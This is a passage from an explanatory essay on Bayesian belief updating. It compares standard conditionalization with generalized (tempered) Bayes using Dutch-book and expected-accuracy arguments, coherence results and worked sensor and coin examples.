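| A | B | +$2 | −$24 | +$20 | −$2 |

The person loses $2 whatever happens. After a report of A, they have bought a bet for $24 and sold the same bet for $20, and the first bet spreads this $4 loss evenly over both reports. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and this one is diachronic because the bets are made at different times. It follows the pattern of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Paul Teller published the first such demonstration in 1973 and credited the idea to David Lewis.

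An even simpler version works with this sensor. The person is 80 percent sure beforehand that the report will be right, and 67 percent sure afterwards, whichever report arrives. They will therefore pay $24 for a bet that pays $30 if the report is right, and sell it for $20 once the report arrives.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) sets out the argument's assumptions. The person learns one of several mutually exclusive propositions with certainty, had a prior opinion about each, and has a fixed response to each. They also value money linearly and maximize expected value. Under these assumptions, conditionalization is the only rule that does not allow a sure loss.

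The argument requires a fixed response to the evidence, since a bookmaker cannot plan the bets for someone who decides how to update only after seeing it. A person who has settled on an exponent in advance has a fixed response, so the argument applies to them. They could refuse the second bet because they see the third one coming, but they would still value the same bet at two different prices without having learned anything that justifies the change by their own standards.

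### Expected accuracy

A second argument, which doesn't involve money, is that conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good a person's beliefs are given what is true. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved this in *Justifying conditionalisation*. The main condition is that the measure be strictly proper, which means that when expected scores are calculated using any probability distribution, that distribution scores better than every other. Squared error and logarithmic loss both satisfy this condition.

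The proof, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12*, is short. Once the sensor has reported A, only the cases in which it reports A still matter. The person's original probabilities for those cases, rescaled to sum to one, are the conditional probabilities. By strict propriety, adopting these probabilities gives the highest expected accuracy, as calculated with the same probabilities. In the sensor example, moving to 0.8 gives an expected squared error of 0.160, while moving to 2/3 gives 0.178.

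Someone with a lower expected score could still do well, so Pettigrew also discusses a stronger argument, which he developed with Briggs. It shows that someone who violates conditionalization could have had beliefs that were more accurate overall in every possible case. For example, the belief that the sensor's report is right goes from 0.8 to 2/3. The squared errors of these two beliefs add up to 0.151 if the report is right and 1.084 if it is wrong. Someone whose belief was 0.733 both times would have lower totals, 0.142 and 1.076.

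### Predictable drift

Under standard Bayes, the expected posterior equals the prior, but under the generalized rule it may not. Suppose the prior probability of A is 0.9. The person then expects a report of A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

| | After a report of A | After a report of B | Expected posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayes | 0.973 | 0.692 | 0.900 |
| Generalized Bayes, η = 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.914 |

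The exponent cuts the fall in probability after B by 61 percent but the rise after A by only 35 percent. The person can therefore predict that reading the sensor will, on average, make them more confident in what they already believe. If the prior were 0.1, the expected posterior would be 0.086.

A bookmaker can use this drift to guarantee that the person loses money. The person sells the bookmaker a bet that pays $100 if A is true for $90, and a second bet that pays $12.92 if the sensor reports B for $3.36. After the report, they buy back the first bet at their new price, which is $81.82 if the sensor reported B and $94.74 otherwise. Either way they lose $1.38, which is $100 times the expected rise in their probability for A.

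### Whose likelihoods?

People who use a smaller exponent have a natural reply. All three calculations assume that the sensor is right 80 percent of the time, which is exactly what these people doubt. If they really think that it is right two times in three, the results change:

| | If the person believes 80 percent | If the person believes 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price of $30 if the report is right | $24 | $20 |
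| Expected squared error of moving to 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| Expected squared error of moving to 2/3 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Expected posterior from a prior of 0.9 | 0.914 | 0.900 |

The person no longer pays $24 for the bet, moving to 2/3 becomes the more accurate choice, and the drift disappears. So the reply works for two hypotheses and one sensor, but it does so by making the person a standard Bayesian with different likelihoods, for whom the exponent is only a convenient way to calculate.

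This person must also use the different likelihoods everywhere else. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, derive the conditions under which a single wrong model could produce both a person's updating rule and their forecast of their own future beliefs. In the example, the possible posteriors of 0.947 and 0.818 average to the prior of 0.9 only if a report of A has a probability of 0.633, which is what a sensor with an accuracy of 2/3 implies. If someone updates with an exponent of 0.5 but still forecasts a report of A with a probability of 0.74, no single model could produce their beliefs, and the bookmaker is still guaranteed the $1.38.

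Statisticians often do something similar when they compute a generalized posterior and then forecast new data with the original likelihoods. Wu and Martin propose applying the exponent to each hypothesis's forecast as well, which would remove the inconsistency in this example.

With three or more hypotheses, there may be no likelihoods for which the update agrees with Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang recount a result by Shmaya and Yariv that a set of possible posteriors is consistent with Bayes' rule if the prior is a weighted average of all of them, with positive weights. The posteriors for the three equally probable coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, fail this test at η = 0.5, because the fair coin gains probability whichever way the toss lands. The person would sell a bet that pays $300 if the coin is fair for $100 before the toss, and buy it back for about $107.60 afterwards.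 The bookmaker can guarantee this loss without assuming anything about the likelihoods, so distrust of the likelihoods is no defence.

One could coherently answer that the posterior is a tool for choosing a good hypothesis and is not meant to set betting odds, but this gives up part of what makes the posterior a belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) holds that people who update with general losses must be prepared to post odds based on their posterior, like any other Bayesian.

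### What the arguments require when every hypothesis is false

When the model is wrong, the same arguments support standard Bayes less than they seem to. If every hypothesis on the list is false, a bet on any of them will lose, and someone who knows this should give each one a probability of zero. Bissiri and colleagues cite Goldstein's 1981 remark that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

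A posterior can still describe beliefs about which hypothesis is KL-best. But conditionalization then requires the probability of the data *given that a hypothesis is KL-best*, which can differ from the probability the hypothesis itself assigns to the data. Suppose someone knows that a coin's true probability of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, but compares the hypotheses that it is 3/4 and that it is 1/4. The 3/4 hypothesis is KL-best if the truth is 2/3, and the 1/4 hypothesis is KL-best if the truth is 1/3. Heads is twice as probable in the first case, so observing heads should double the odds that the 3/4 hypothesis is KL-best.

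Standard Bayes with the listed hypotheses would triple those odds. An exponent of 0.63, the critical exponent from Grünwald and van Ommen's reweighted model, doubles them. A person who uses this exponent here is conditionalizing, while one who gives the likelihoods full weight can be sold a Dutch book. The example favours the exponent because the person knows what the truth could be and the possibilities are symmetric. Without that knowledge, the arguments for conditionalization do not support any particular exponent, including 1.

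### Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's argument

Bissiri and colleagues argue for the rule without assuming that any of the hypotheses is true. They suppose that a person wants to find the value of θ with the smallest average loss over the unknown process that generates the data. For example, if the loss is the distance between θ and an observation, this value is the median. The person starts with a prior about where the value lies and updates it using the losses on the data.

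Their coherence requirement is that updating on one loss and then on another must give the same belief as updating once on the sum:

update(update(prior, loss₁), loss₂) = update(prior, loss₁ + loss₂)

They choose the new belief by minimizing the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, much as Strzalecki does. They then prove that coherence requires the penalty to be the KL divergence, which leads to

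posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × e^(−loss of θ)

The weighting is exponential because the update must be coherent. If an update multiplies the prior by a function f of the loss, coherence requires f(loss₁) × f(loss₂) to equal f(loss₁ + loss₂). Among well-behaved functions that fall as the loss rises, only those of the form e^(−w × loss), for some positive w, satisfy this equation.

Every positive w satisfies the requirement, so coherence cannot determine its value. For logarithmic loss, w is the exponent η. For other losses, the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose someone wants to know the median journey time to work, considers 20, 30 and 40 minutes equally probable, and observes a journey of 32 minutes. With w set to one, the probability of 30 minutes rises to 99.7 percent if they measure the loss in minutes, but only to 36 percent if they measure it in hours.

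Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w. One is to make the expected loss from a single observation equal to the expected loss from the prior, where a value's loss under the prior is the logarithm of how many times less probable it is than the most probable value. For squared error, a normal prior and a noise variance of σ², this gives w = 1/(2σ²), the same weight as in the normal likelihood. Another way is to judge how many observations the prior should count as.

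For logarithmic loss, however, they fix the exponent at 1, whether or not the model is true. Their argument therefore supports the form of the generalized rule but not the practice of lowering the exponent. It doesn't rule out that practice either, because when the model is wrong, coherence gives no more reason to choose 1 than 0.5. SafeBayes fits their argument less well, because it chooses the exponent again as data arrive, which can break the requirement that updating in steps gives the same result as updating all at once.

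### Why one cannot have both kinds of consistency

The three-coin example shows that coherence in this sense does not prevent a sure loss. Cripps proves that the conflict is general. If the final belief must not depend on how the evidence is divided, and three other axioms hold, every updating rule amounts to transforming the prior, applying standard Bayes and then reversing the transformation. For an exponent of 0.5, the transformation squares the odds, so prior odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. After a report of A from the better sensor, Bayes' rule raises them to 324 to 1, and taking the square root gives final odds of 18 to 1.

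Cripps then adds the condition that the prior must always be a weighted average of the possible posteriors, so a person never knows in advance which way their beliefs will move. With at least three hypotheses, standard Bayes is the only continuous rule that satisfies all these conditions and accepts conclusive evidence as conclusive.

Any departure from standard Bayes therefore loses a desirable property. The generalized rule gives the same result however the evidence is divided, but beliefs can drift predictably. Linear averaging with weights set in advance avoids the drift, but its result depends on how the evidence is divided. Cripps also shows that any rule without drift is equivalent, at each update, to standard Bayes with the wrong likelihoods.

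Which failure is worse depends on how the rule is used. A bookmaker is unlikely to exploit a statistician who analyses one data set and reports an estimate, but it would be awkward for the statistician if that estimate depended on how the data were split into batches. A trader who quotes prices before and after each piece of news has more reason to avoid drift.

### Putting the doubt into the model

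The main alternative to an exponent is to add the suspected errors to the list of hypotheses and update by standard Bayesian conditionalization, which also makes the update more cautious. Suppose a person considers A and B equally likely, and thinks the sensor is equally likely to be working or broken. A working sensor is right 80 percent of the time, and a broken one reports A or B at random. A report of A is then right with probability 0.65, so it raises the odds on A to 1.86 to 1, instead of the 4 to 1 for a sensor known to work.

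The larger model can also detect a broken sensor. If ten reports divide evenly between A and B, the probability that the sensor is broken rises from 50 to 90 percent. Someone who uses the generalized rule with the original two hypotheses ends at even odds between A and B and learns nothing about the sensor. Treating η as an unknown and estimating it with Bayes' rule does not help in the same way, because the estimate tends to be close to one even when the model is badly wrong.

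Noor and Yang give a principled reason to prefer this approach. One of their axioms is that a person who would make the same choice whichever of two processes had produced a signal should also make that choice without knowing which one did. The generalized rule can violate this axiom. Suppose a lamp lights up after one of the three coins is tossed, and the person thinks it is equally likely to signal heads or tails. If they knew which it signaled, they would pay $35 for a $100 bet on the fair coin in either case. Without knowing, they regard the lamp as uninformative and will pay at most $33.33.

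Suppose a person keeps this axiom and Noor and Yang's other Bayesian axioms, but lets the rarity of a signal affect their trust in it. Noor and Yang prove that this person must update by Bayes' rule on a mixture of the stated likelihoods and an alternative. They conclude that doubt about the source of the evidence calls for a larger model rather than a different updating rule. This is persuasive when the person can say how probable the alternative makes each signal.

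### What a larger model costs

The larger model needs a prior for the new possibilities, which may be as hard to justify as an exponent. If the person thought the sensor had a 10 percent chance of being broken, a report of A would raise the odds to 3.35 to 1 instead of 1.86 to 1. The person can correct a bad guess about the sensor if they can check the accuracy of enough reports, but with only a few, the guess matters about as much as the choice of η would.

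Larger models can also require detailed assumptions about things the analyst does not care about. Bissiri and colleagues analysed 15,608 genetic measurements from each of 918 colon cancer patients to find variants linked to survival. A full Bayesian model needs a prior for how the underlying risk of death changes over time, and the results can depend on that prior. They avoided specifying this prior by using a loss based only on the order of the deaths. Unlike a full model, their posterior cannot predict how long a patient will live.

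Sometimes the analyst has no larger model to write down. Bissiri and colleagues give the example of an expert who says that a quantity is close to zero. To use Bayes' rule, the analyst would need the probability of this remark under every possible value of the quantity, which requires some idea of what else the expert might have said. A loss that grows with the distance from zero is much easier to specify, although the analyst must still judge how much weight to give it.

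A more basic difficulty is that an analyst may suspect an error without knowing what it is. She cannot assign likelihoods to a hypothesis she has not thought of, and a catch-all hypothesis of "something else" does not imply a probability for any particular observation. The accuracy argument offers little guidance here because, as Carr points out in *Epistemic Expansions*, theories of epistemic value usually compare only beliefs that share the same concepts, so they do not determine when a person should add new possibilities.

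Someone with this kind of doubt can also leave the posterior alone and make decisions cautiously. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models a person who has a prior over several models, fears that the true one is missing, and hedges against this. The concern fades if one of the models explains past observations well. This approach suits someone who has to choose an action, such as how much insurance to buy. But a researcher who wants to know which variables matter in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression would still get the wrong answer, because the posterior is unchanged.
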